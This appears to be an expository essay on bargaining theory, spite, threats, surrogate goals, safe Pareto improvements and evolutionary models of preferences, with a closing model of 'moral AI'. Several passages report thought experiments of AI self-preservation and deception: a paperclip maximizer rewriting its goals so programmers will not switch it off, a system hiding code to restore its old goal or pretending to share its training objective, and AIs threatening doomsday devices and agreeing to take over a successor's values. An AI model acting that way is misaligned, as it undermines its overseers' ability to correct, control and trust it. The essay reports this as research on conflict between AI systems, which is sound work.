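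Proud agents also do badly when they meet each other. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one cannot bear to receive less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. If both are like this, they get nothing. Suppose ordinary agents split the money equally with each other, and a fraction h of all agents insist on $80. Insisting then earns an average of 80(1 − h) dollars, and being ordinary earns 50(1 − h) + 20h. Insisting earns more only if h is below 60%. At exactly 60%, both kinds average $32, compared with $50 if nobody insisted.

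### How the value of extra resources affects the willingness to fight

Agents also differ in how much they value additional resources. Let A and B dispute 100 units. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the war destroys 10 units, so the winner gets 90 and the loser gets nothing. The smallest share an agent will accept instead of fighting depends on its utility function:

| Agent | Utility of x units | Smallest share it accepts |
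|---|---|---|
| Values each extra unit less | √x | 22.5 |
| Values all units equally | x | 45 |
| Needs at least 80 units | 1 if x is 80 or more, otherwise 0 | 80 |

How odd an agent's goal is doesn't affect which row it belongs in. A person who feeds her family with the first few units and buys a second boat with the last few belongs in the top row. A paperclip maximizer that gets the same number of clips from every tonne of steel belongs in the middle row. An agent that only wants to build one enormous telescope, which is useless until finished, belongs in the bottom row.

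Two agents that value each extra unit less than the last can settle on any division that gives both at least 22.5 of the 100 units, while two that value all units equally can settle only if each gets between 45 and 55. The telescope builder cannot agree on a division with either kind of agent, because it needs at least 80 units and the other agent needs at least 22.5. It gambles on war because getting half the units is worth no more to it than getting none.

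The telescope builder might agree to toss a coin for all 100 units, which would give it the same chance of success as the war without destroying anything. Its opponent would also prefer the coin toss to war, although the loser would have a reason to break the agreement, as with the lottery for the throne. The telescope builder is reckless only while it is short of units. If it already owned 80 and a war put them at risk, it would not fight for any prize.

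An agent that values each extra unit less than the last is easier to coexist with but also easier to exploit. An opponent that values all units equally and knows this about the agent can demand up to 77.5 units.

### Spite, indifference, rivalry and revenge

All these agents are indifferent to what happens to their opponents, but others may care. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 report by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. They wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

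We can distinguish spite from other motives by asking which agents would burn down a stranger's house at a small loss to themselves. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't, because the fire would make no paperclips. It might demolish the house for its nails, but it would stop if it found cheaper steel. A rival who wants the stranger's land would burn the house only if the fire helped to get the land. A vengeful agent would do so only if it believed that the owner had wronged it, while a generally spiteful agent would do so whoever the owner was.

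Macé and colleagues count both vengefulness and a desire to harm members of a particular group as conditional kinds of spite. They exclude agents that punish others only to deter them, since these agents would stop if punishment no longer deterred anyone. The distinction is hard to draw in people. Deterrence probably explains why humans became vengeful, but they cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues suggesting that people don't consciously think about deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

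### How spite narrows the bargaining range

A spiteful agent minds war less because it enjoys the other side's losses. It also values winning more because the loser ends up with less. Macé and colleagues describe these effects in words. The calculation below, which is not theirs, adds spite to Fearon's model to estimate the size of the effects.

As before, A wins a prize worth 1 with probability p, and war costs the two sides a and b. Let A subtract s times B's material payoff from its own, and let B subtract t times A's. If A gets a share x in peace, its utility is x − s(1 − x). If they fight, its utility is p − a − s(1 − p − b). Comparing the two, A prefers peace if

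x > p − (a − sb) / (1 + s)

and B, by the same steps, prefers peace if

x < p + (b − ta) / (1 + t)

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the bargaining range:

(a + b)(1 − st) / ((1 + s)(1 + t))

With no spite on either side, the width of the bargaining range is a + b, as in Fearon's model. If a and b are both 0.1 and each side puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's loss, the width falls from 0.2 to about 0.067. With p = 0.6, a deal that both sides accept must now give A between 0.567 and 0.633, rather than between 0.5 and 0.7.

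The range closes when st reaches 1, because whatever pleases one side then displeases the other. For example, two agents with s = t = 1 care only about the difference between their payoffs, and a war that costs both the same amount leaves that difference unchanged. Goodwill widens the range, from 0.2 to 0.6 if each side adds half of the other's payoff to its own.

Spite on one side alone never eliminates the range of deals both sides would accept, but it shifts that range in the spiteful side's favour. If A has a spite weight of 0.5 and B has none, A's minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.567, while B will still concede up to 0.7. A visible grudge can therefore benefit its holder, as the responder's pride does, until the other side has one too.

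Two spiteful agents that know everything about each other can still settle within a narrow range, but their spite means that even a modest advantage from striking first can rule out every agreement. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.65 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. Without spite, both sides can accept any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65. With spite weights of 0.5, A needs at least 0.617 and B will concede at most 0.583, so no division prevents a surprise attack. Between vengeful agents, the weights may be zero until one offends the other, so an offence can make an easily settled dispute hard to settle.

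### When threats pay

A threat is an offer to refrain from harming someone if they make a concession. Suppose that the concession is worth 10 to A, and that carrying out the threat would cost A 1. If B yields with probability q, A gains an average of

10q − (1 − q)

This is positive if q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Threats can therefore benefit A even if they nearly always fail. If B yields one time in ten, A has to carry out nine threats in ten and still gains slightly on average. The harm to B does not appear in the formula, so it matters to A only if it makes B more likely to yield.

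The formula assumes that A will carry out its threat. But once B has refused, A only loses by doing so, and B may realise this. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whom Miller and colleagues quote, suggested in 2008 that an agent could solve this problem by adding a desire for revenge, even at its own expense, to its utility function and showing its opponent the change. General spite would not serve A as well, because A would want to hurt B even after B had paid, so B would have no reason to pay.

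B can defend itself by yielding so rarely that threats lose money. If a threat costs 1 and the demand is worth 10, yielding one time in twenty is rare enough. If the demand is worth 1,000, even one time in a thousand is too often. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could publicly give itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail, but they concede that blackmail is hard to define. Insisting on $80 of the $100 looks like blackmail, but it is not obvious how this differs from asking for $50, or from a barista refusing to hand over a coffee until the customer pays. An agent that refused every firm demand would lose many good deals.

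### Whether agents that want to prevent something are easier to threaten

An upside-focused agent, such as the paperclip maximizer, wants to create something and counts little or nothing as bad. A downside-focused agent gives most weight to preventing something, such as suffering. The downside-focused agent seems more exposed to threats, because a threatener cannot reduce the number of paperclips below zero but can keep creating suffering for as long as it has the means.

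For example, one agent can turn 100 units of steel into 100 paperclips, and another can use 100 units of resources to prevent 100 units of suffering. A threatener demands 10 units from each. If it can destroy only five units of steel by spending one unit, the first agent loses less by refusing than by paying. If it can create 50 units of suffering by spending one unit, the second agent loses much more by refusing.

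The result depends heavily on what the threatener can easily do. A threatener that could blow up all the steel would have just as much leverage over the clip-maker, and an agent that expects to fill a galaxy with paperclips has a lot to lose. The lack of an upper limit matters mainly when the threatener's resources are large compared with what the target hopes to achieve.

An agent that is easier to harm is not necessarily easier to threaten profitably. A downside-focused agent has a stronger reason to become known for never yielding, and threateners who believed this would gain nothing by threatening it. But some may test it, and it would lose 50 in each test, while the clip-maker would lose only five.

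### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

An agent that cannot stop threats may be able to redirect them. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can then demand money by threatening to make the sphere. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her. Preventing the sphere is a surrogate goal, which an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Yudkowsky independently arrived at something similar.

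Suppose Alice loses 10 if she pays Bob and 50 if he carries out a threat against her original goal, and that she pays half the time. She loses an average of 30 by her original values without the sphere, and 5 with it. Bob gains 4.5 on average either way, if he loses 1 by carrying out either threat.

Bob's indifference matters because if threats against the sphere worked less well than death threats, he would have a reason to punish Alice for adopting the goal, and he would target her life. If threats against the sphere worked better, she would attract more extortion. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal that leaves threats exactly as profitable as before, but admits this is difficult because the price of platinum may change.

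Alice must also convince Bob that she cares about platinum spheres. People usually infer what others value from how they behave, and Alice avoids danger every day but never does anything about spheres. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that she could spend money on preventing spheres to prove she cares, but this would waste resources she wants for other things. Bob may also know things that Alice doesn't. If platinum is hard for him to obtain, for example, he will go back to death threats unless Alice makes threats about spheres more tempting, and she would then lose more to extortion.

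Yudkowsky objected that an agent would not keep such a goal. Once Alice truly dreads the sphere, she has a reason to protect herself from threats to make it, perhaps by adopting another surrogate goal or by deleting this one. Baumann answers that she could also make herself value keeping her new goals, though he isn't sure this is satisfactory.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They prepared 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user, for example by saying they will spend money spreading rumours about the user's restaurant. In another version of each scenario, the threatener threatens to burn the same amount of their own money instead. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

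Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked best, and a procedure with three separate queries worked almost as well. In this procedure, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. It also had the fewest side effects. When money was about to burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the procedure changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

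The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2024 or earlier. Even the stronger ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers instructed them not to. The experiment also had no actual threatener, so it tested whether a model can treat burning money like a real loss, but not whether anyone would choose to burn money instead of spreading rumours.

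### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call a change safe if it is guaranteed to be a Pareto improvement however the sides would otherwise have bargained. Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements.

In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament lets a commission decide whether to claim it. If both commissions claim the desert, the countries' armies fight a devastating war. The parliaments could instead tell the commissions to leave the armies at home, but to act as if conflicting claims were still as bad as war.

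| | Both claim | One claims, one yields | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed: payoff to the countries | −3 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |
| Unarmed: payoff the commissions act on | −3 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |
| Unarmed: payoff to the countries | 1 each | 2 and 0 | 1 each |

The commissions act on the same numbers with or without armies, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Neither parliament has to predict how often this will happen. For example, if each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Each parliament has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because an armed country facing an unarmed one would get 5 and leave its rival with −5.

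Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, apply the idea to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both expect the other to swerve, neither will agree to settle it by tossing a coin. But they could each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, having agreed what each of them will do and pay for every combination. In one version of the game, each driver loses 9 in a crash but only 2 on average if both write "dare", and no other combination leaves either driver worse off than making the same choices on the road. When the players can also make deals with outsiders, such improvements exist in almost every game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. They don't exist for two agents whose spite has reached st = 1, since nothing can benefit both.

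All this depends on the commissions really caring about the numbers. A commission that knows that an unarmed clash is harmless may claim the desert more often. The other parliament would expect this and might refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda discusses this problem and several others. For example, an agent might bargain harder because it expects failed bargaining to do little harm, or two agents might insist on different improvements, creating a new dispute. Oesterheld has pointed out that an improvement on the default strategy isn't necessarily better than every other strategy an agent could have chosen.

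*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes renegotiation to avoid some of these difficulties. Each agent keeps its original demand and proposes a less destructive outcome only if the demands are incompatible. In the Center's example, one AI system demands half the control over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree in advance that if they clash, each will try to take over without using the device. The Center reports that, under certain assumptions, agents would choose to take part in such a scheme and lose no more than if they had given in completely. But they must be able to check how their opponent would have bargained if they had refused to take part. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies schemes in which agents make promises and others can detect afterwards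 if they break them.

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that earlier systems, or the people directing them, will first make crude commitments that rule these improvements out.

### Agents that rewrite their own goals

Surrogate goals require an agent to change its utility function. A paperclip maximizer would usually avoid such a change, because it would make fewer paperclips if it had a different goal. Miller and colleagues argue that changing its goals could still help an AI system achieve its original ones, if other agents can at least partly observe the change and treat the system better as a result. Acting as if its goals had changed might not be enough, because other agents would still worry about what the system would do once it no longer needed them.

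Their paper opens with a story about programmers considering whether to switch off a paperclip maximizer. The machine rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Later it becomes powerful enough to turn the programmers into paperclips, but it no longer wants to.

Such a change is risky. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance and both adopt a goal that gives half weight to each product. A stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their shared values the extra thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The original paperclip maximizer has now agreed, in two voluntary steps, to hate paperclips. It could have protected itself by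 ruling out any later change that would be bad by its original goal. Its allies also take a risk, because they cannot rely on its new goal if a later change could easily erase it, and it may have hidden a program that will restore the old one.

Some visible changes are mistakes. Suppose an AI system that cannot lie has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they cannot tell which it is. The honest system would say so if the castle were strong, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. If the defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, the honest system loses 50 on average, while a system that everybody knows can lie loses 20.

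Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal in every environment. The weak version holds that almost any such combination is possible in at least one environment. Their argument counts only against the strong version, because how an AI system rewrites its goals would depend on how intelligent it is and whom it has to deal with. An AI system far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to change its goals. But if many equally advanced systems were struggling to survive and failed to limit their competition, Miller and colleagues argue that each would have to give up nearly all of its original goal to win favourable treatment from the others.

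The argument doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, which concerns only what is possible in principle. It is a stronger objection to predictions that start from an AI system's first goal and assume that the goal will never change. Miller and colleagues add that the argument is no reason to think advanced AI is less dangerous.

### Making AI systems less spiteful

An AI system may also acquire spite without choosing it. Macé and colleagues suspect that training could favour spite, for instance by rewarding systems for beating each other. They propose judging systems on absolute performance instead, and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. Developers could also reward systems for benefiting others, search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it, and remove examples of pointless retaliation from human feedback. But people will sometimes want an AI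 system to punish cheats, so developers need tests that distinguish deterrence from spite.

Macé and colleagues concede that these measures could backfire. Others may offer worse deals to an AI system that shares human values if they think it has become less spiteful. In the example with one spiteful side, removing A's spite lowers the share that A must receive from 0.567 to 0.5, and a well-informed opponent could take advantage of this. They expect the effect to be small, because opponents may not know how spiteful the system is or may already have committed themselves to a demand. This seems fair, since an opponent that cannot see the change has no reason to lower its offers, while the system becomes more willing to accept them.

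They also argue that the measures would matter most if efforts to give AI systems human values fail, in which case people would lose little if a system without those values got a worse deal. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. They list risk-seeking and excessive concern for honour or status as other preferences that might be worth discouraging for the same reason.

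The proposals work only if developers can influence the final goals of a system whose training has otherwise gone wrong. If the system's early tendencies shape its later goals, developers have to predict which tendencies training will produce and which of them will last. If only the finished training objective matters, a less competitive objective may help, unless the system merely pretends to share it. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this will work, but they think some of the measures are easy enough for developers to try anyway.

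## Which preferences survive when material success breeds copies

A visible dislike of unfairness can win an agent more units in a bargain. For that dislike to become common, the agents that have it must also leave more copies than their rivals. Economists study when this happens with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, survey the work that followed. The approach has four steps:

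1. Each agent has preferences, which may include fairness, spite or anything else.
2. Chance brings agents together to play a game, and each does what best serves its own preferences, given what it expects the others to do.
3. The game gives each agent a material payoff.
4. Agents with larger material payoffs leave more copies, which inherit their preferences through genes, upbringing or imitation.

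A preference spreads only through the behaviour it causes, both in the agents who have it and in others who respond to it. To test a preference, analysts usually suppose that everyone has it and then add a few agents, called mutants, with a different one. The original preference is evolutionarily stable if the residents who have it earn more on average than the mutants whenever the mutants are rare enough.

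Alger and Weibull describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets nothing. The residents care only about their material payoffs, so they always defect. The mutants value mutual cooperation at 7 instead of 2, so they are willing to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate. If players can see each other's preferences, two mutants who meet can cooperate and get 2 each, while players in every other pair defect and get 1 each. When mutants are 1% of the population, they average 1.01 and the residents average 1, so the mutants spread.

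If preferences are hidden, a mutant will cooperate only if it sees at least a one in four chance that its partner will cooperate too. When only 1% of the population are mutants, they will defect like everyone else. Their taste for cooperation doesn't affect what anyone does, so selection neither spreads nor removes it.

### Why some distortion nearly always pays

The mutants in this example gain by cooperating with each other. An unusual preference can also increase an agent's material payoff when mutants never meet, because it can change the behaviour of selfish opponents, meaning those that want only their own material payoff. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) proved in *What to Maximize if You Must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting an agent's goals away from its material payoff, some amount of the distortion increases that payoff. The distortion could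 be altruism, spite, a concern for status or overconfidence.

We can read one of their examples as a market with two producers. Each producer's earnings per unit are 19 minus its own output minus half its rival's output. An overconfident producer overestimates its earnings per unit by 1, and its rival knows this.

| | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is overconfident | 7.60 | 7.60 | 57.76 | 57.76 |
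| Only A is overconfident | 8.13 | 7.47 | 58.02 | 55.75 |
| Both are overconfident | 8.00 | 8.00 | 56.00 | 56.00 |

A's overconfidence makes it produce too much, which would lower its payoff by 0.28 if B kept its output the same. But B expects A to produce more and cuts its own output. This raises A's payoff by 0.54, so A gains overall from its mistake.

This works in general because small mistakes do an agent very little harm. If A overestimated each unit's earnings by only 0.1, its loss would be about a hundredth as large, but its gain from B's reaction would still be about a tenth as large. A small enough distortion therefore benefits the agent whenever it moves the opponent in a helpful direction. If a little altruism helps an agent, a little spite will usually hurt it, because spite moves the opponent the other way.

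In this market, overconfidence spreads until every producer overestimates by exactly 1. Any producer with a larger or smaller bias would then earn less than the others. Each producer earns 56, although they would all earn 57.76 if nobody were overconfident.

Producers might instead differ in how spiteful they are. Alger and Weibull report a formula from Possajennikov (2000) that implies the stable producer in this market subtracts a quarter of its rival's profit from its own when deciding what to do. Like the overconfident producer, it makes eight units and earns 56. Selection can therefore make one population overconfident and another spiteful, depending on which distortion was available for it to act on, and the two can still behave identically.

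Spite evolves here because each producer makes less when a rival makes more. Altruism evolves if each agent works harder when the other does, again as long as preferences are visible. Alger and Weibull suggest that a community that hunted big game in teams could have sustained more altruism than one that gathered roots and berries, since a hunter's effort is worth more when the others also work hard.

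Heifetz and colleagues' theorem shows that a population will not become entirely selfish, but it does not identify which preferences will replace selfishness. It also assumes that agents can adjust their actions by small amounts, so it does not cover games with only a few possible actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

A visible commitment can still benefit an agent in some of those games. In one version of Hawk-Dove, two agents get −1 each if both fight and 2 each if both yield. If only one fights, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two selfish agents each fight with a probability of two-thirds and average 0.67. But a selfish agent always yields to an opponent who is visibly committed to fighting, so committed fighters get 4 in nearly every encounter while they are rare. As they spread, they meet each other more often and get −1 each time they do. The two types do equally well once committed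 fighters make up about 77% of the population (10/13), when both average only about 0.15.

### Whether other agents can see the preference

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) analysed games with a finite number of actions in which agents always, never or sometimes see each other's preferences. If preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give both players more if they both used it. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. A population in which everyone chooses *b* is not stable, because mutants can choose *b* with residents and *a* with each other. Mutual defection in Alger and Weibull's prisoner's dilemma is unstable for the same reason, but mutual cooperation is stable.

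Preferences that lead to an efficient outcome don't always survive. In the Hawk-Dove example, the efficient outcome is for everyone to yield, but a committed fighter would do very well among yielders.

If preferences are always hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, meaning that nobody could get more by changing only their own action. Dekel and colleagues also showed that every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who changed would get less, is stable. A population that always chooses *b* now survives, because a mutant that chooses *a* gets nothing from nearly everyone it meets. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is mutual defection.

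When preferences are hidden, selection favours selfish behaviour. Opponents cannot treat a mutant differently from anyone else, so the mutant can do no better than choose the action with the highest material payoff. Two 2001 papers, one by Ely and Yilankaya and the other by Ok and Vega-Redondo, reached similar conclusions. Ok and Vega-Redondo studied games in which doing more of anything brings diminishing returns, and proved that, in a large enough population, selfishness is stable against every hidden preference that leads to different behaviour. They also showed that the result fails when preferences are visible and moving first would be an advantage, because an agent visibly committed to the action it would choose as first mover then does better than a selfish one.

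The survivors need not want material payoffs for their own sake, since selection acts only on what they do.

Most real agents can see each other's preferences only partly. Heifetz and colleagues model this in the market with two producers. If each producer can see the other's bias half the time, the stable overestimate falls from 1 to about 0.5. If they can see it a tenth of the time, the stable overestimate is about 0.1. It reaches zero, leaving the producers selfish, only in the extreme case where they never see each other's bias.

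In games with a few actions, stability can change more abruptly. Dekel and colleagues found that some strict equilibria that are stable when preferences are hidden stop being stable if players have even a tiny chance of seeing each other's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that all strict equilibria remain stable if players instead get a signal that reveals almost nothing about the opponent, however often the signal appears.

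Norman (2004), in *Dynamically Stable Preferences*, examined players who always see each other's preferences, but not quite accurately. Each player is biased towards one of two actions, and the biases spread according to the replicator dynamics. In a prisoner's dilemma, biases that lead to cooperation can persist if defecting gains a player less against a cooperator than against another defector. Strong enough biases then make each player want to cooperate as long as the other probably will. Norman found that the biases that lead to defection are stable if defecting instead gains more against a cooperator, as it does with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

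### Homo moralis

The case for selfishness when preferences are hidden also assumes that agents meet at random. But relatives, neighbours and members of the same religion meet each other more often than they would by chance, and they often share preferences. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which hidden preferences would be stable in such a population.

They measure the tendency of agents with the same preferences to be paired with each other using an index of assortativity, σ. For a preference so rare that its holders would almost never meet by chance, σ is the probability that one holder is paired with another. If siblings interact only with each other, and each child copies the preferences of a randomly chosen parent, σ is 1/2. This is because usually only one parent has the rare preference, and a sibling has an even chance of copying the same parent.

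The stable agent is one they call homo moralis. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff of an agent that does x when its partner does y. The utility of homo moralis is

(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

The first part is what the agent will actually get, and the second is what it would get if its partner did the same. Alger and Weibull compare this to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The number k is the degree of morality, so an agent with k = 0 is selfish and one with k = 1 always does what would be best if both did it.

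Alger and Weibull proved that the stable k equals σ. To see why, suppose that residents do y and a few mutants do x. A mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average material payoff is

(1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x)

This is the utility function of homo moralis with k = σ. Residents with this degree of morality already do what would be best for a rare mutant, so no mutant can get more by doing something else. If residents have a different k that leads them to act differently, some mutant can do better than they do.

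Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If its partner cooperates, homo moralis gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and

(1 − k) × 5 + k × 1 = 5 − 4k

from defecting. Cooperation is at least as good if k is 1/2 or more, so mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium. If its partner defects, homo moralis gets 1 from defecting and 3k from cooperating, so mutual defection is an equilibrium only if k is 1/3 or less.

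Selection gives the same threshold. If σ is 0.6, a rare defector in a population of cooperators averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, less than the cooperators' 3. If σ is 0.4, it averages 3.4, and defectors spread.

The threshold of 1/2 applies when agents must either cooperate or defect. If they can also randomise, homo moralis never cooperates when k is 1/4 or less, sometimes cooperates when k is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperates when k is 2/3 or more. At k = 1/2 it cooperates two-thirds of the time. A cooperator with k = 1/2 can raise its utility from 3 to 3.045 by defecting one time in ten, because it then imagines its partner also defecting only one time in ten.

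Homo moralis isn't an altruist, because it puts no weight on its partner's payoff. It also doesn't need to know whether its partner resembles it. When two players compete for a fixed total, any homo moralis with k below 1 behaves exactly like a selfish agent. It also behaves selfishly when its payoff does not depend on what others do.

Altruism can evolve if agents that tend to meet their own kind can also see each other's preferences. Alger and Weibull modelled adult siblings who work and may share what they produce. They found that less altruism evolves in harsher environments, although help is worth more there. Work is hard to avoid in such environments, so a slightly selfish sibling can count on an altruistic one to have something to share, which makes altruists easier to exploit.

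All these results take σ as given, but real agents often choose their partners. If defectors can seek out cooperators, or cooperators can avoid defectors, how often like meets like will change with the mix of types in the population.

### Why small populations favour spite

Even when agents meet at random and preferences are hidden, selfishness may not be stable in a small population. If one of N agents is a mutant, it can meet only residents, while each resident meets the mutant with probability 1/(N − 1). Any harm the mutant does to its partners therefore falls only on residents and lowers their average payoff.

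Suppose the residents do x and the mutant does y. The mutant averages π(y, x), and the residents average

(π(x, y) + (N − 2) × π(x, x)) / (N − 1)

The mutant leaves more copies if its average is higher. It cannot affect π(x, x), so the best it can do is maximise

π(y, x) − π(x, y) / (N − 1)

An agent that wanted to maximise this in a population of N would be spiteful, with a weight of 1/(N − 1) on its opponent's payoff. The weight is 1 for two agents, 0.5 for three and about 0.01 for 100, so the spite weight of 0.5 in the earlier bargaining example would suit a population of three. Schaffer described this effect in 1988 in a model in which selection acts directly on strategies.

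An agent can be spiteful without attacking anyone. In a model by Huck and Oechssler, which Alger and Weibull describe, agents take turns proposing how to divide 2 units. The proposer can offer an equal split or keep nearly everything, say 1.9, and the responder can accept or reject the offer. Suppose there are ten agents, and all of them make unfair offers. Nine are selfish and accept anything, but the tenth rejects unfair offers.

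The tenth agent gets 1.9 as proposer and nothing as responder. A selfish agent always gets 0.1 as responder, but it has a one in nine chance of making its offer to the tenth agent, which will reject it, so it averages only 1.69 as proposer. Its total is 1.79, less than the tenth agent's 1.9. The tenth agent loses 0.1 by rejecting unfair offers, but its rivals lose more on average. With 20 agents the two types would do equally well, and in a larger population the selfish agents would do better.

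N is the number of agents competing to leave copies, which may be far smaller than the number alive. Three firms competing for one national market have more reason to harm each other than thousands of wheat farmers do. If the three firms also compete with firms abroad, a firm that harms one of the other two also helps its foreign rivals, so spite gives it less of an advantage.

### Moral AI that erodes the demand for it

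Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, apply the indirect evolutionary approach to people who let AI systems act for them. In their model, a technology that helps cooperative people trust each other also makes them less common.

Pairs of people meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma. Some are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation and will cooperate if they think their partner is likely to. Nobody can tell which type their partner is. Each person chooses between a moral AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which does whatever its user wants. Both AIs are free, and before playing, each person sees which one the other has chosen.

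In Ao and Wu's illustration, the material payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the extra benefit is worth 3. Without the moral AI, people cooperate only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators, and even then they may all defect. If only a third are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets 1, so selection does not change each type's share of the population.

The moral AI lets some of these people cooperate. A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI cooperates when it sees that its partner has a moral AI, because it knows the partner will cooperate. But a selfish partner who sees the moral AI takes advantage of it. At these payoffs, 60% of the conditional cooperators choose the moral AI, and no selfish people do.

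| | Average material payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI | 1.4 |
| Selfish people | 1.8 |

The moral AI succeeds at first, raising the population's average payoff from 1 to about 1.59. Conditional cooperators average about 1.16, slightly more than before, but selfish people gain much more, so the share of selfish people grows. Users of the moral AI then meet more people who exploit them, and fewer people choose it. Once only a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators, nobody uses the moral AI. Everyone defects and gets 1 again, but half the conditional cooperators have disappeared.

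The conclusion holds under small changes to the assumptions. If people see their partner's AI only half the time, the moral AI is less useful and people abandon it sooner, when conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population. If the moral AI's restriction fails 10% of the time, people keep using it until that share falls to about 15.5%, because its users can occasionally defect while their partners still mostly trust them.

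If people can refuse to deal with anyone who has an unconstrained AI, there is an equilibrium in which even selfish people choose the moral AI. Everyone then cooperates and gets a payoff of 3, so selection against conditional cooperators stops. But Ao and Wu show that other equilibria remain in which selfish people do better, and the model does not determine which equilibrium people will reach.

The result also depends on the moral AI being unable to protect itself. The model does not include an AI that cooperates only with others bound to do the same. Ao and Wu cite Tennenholtz (2004), who showed that programs that can read each other's code can sustain cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma. An AI that cooperated conditionally would get 3 from its own kind and 1 from a defector, and the defector would also get only 1. Selfish people would no longer profit from cooperators and would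 have a reason to adopt the conditional AI themselves. It would need to verify how another AI will behave, which is much harder than checking its brand.

Ao and Wu's paper is theoretical, so it provides no evidence about how quickly this could happen. The payoffs in their illustration are chosen for convenience, and people's success depends on many things besides these encounters. Preferences may take generations to change if children inherit them from their parents, whereas developers can redesign an AI system in months. The model is more useful as a warning about cooperation that others can exploit than as a forecast.

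### What the theorems leave out

Most of these results cover one established preference facing one rare mutant at a time, with no further mutations. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel argue that predictions require a model of how the whole mix of preferences changes over time.

Continuing mutation would change Ao and Wu's conclusion. When a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators, both types get the same payoff, so selection stops. If a few children of selfish parents became conditional cooperators in each generation, and fewer changed the other way, the share of conditional cooperators would rise above a sixth and some people would start using the moral AI again. The population would settle where selection removed conditional cooperators as fast as mutation added them, and demand for the moral AI would be small but not zero.

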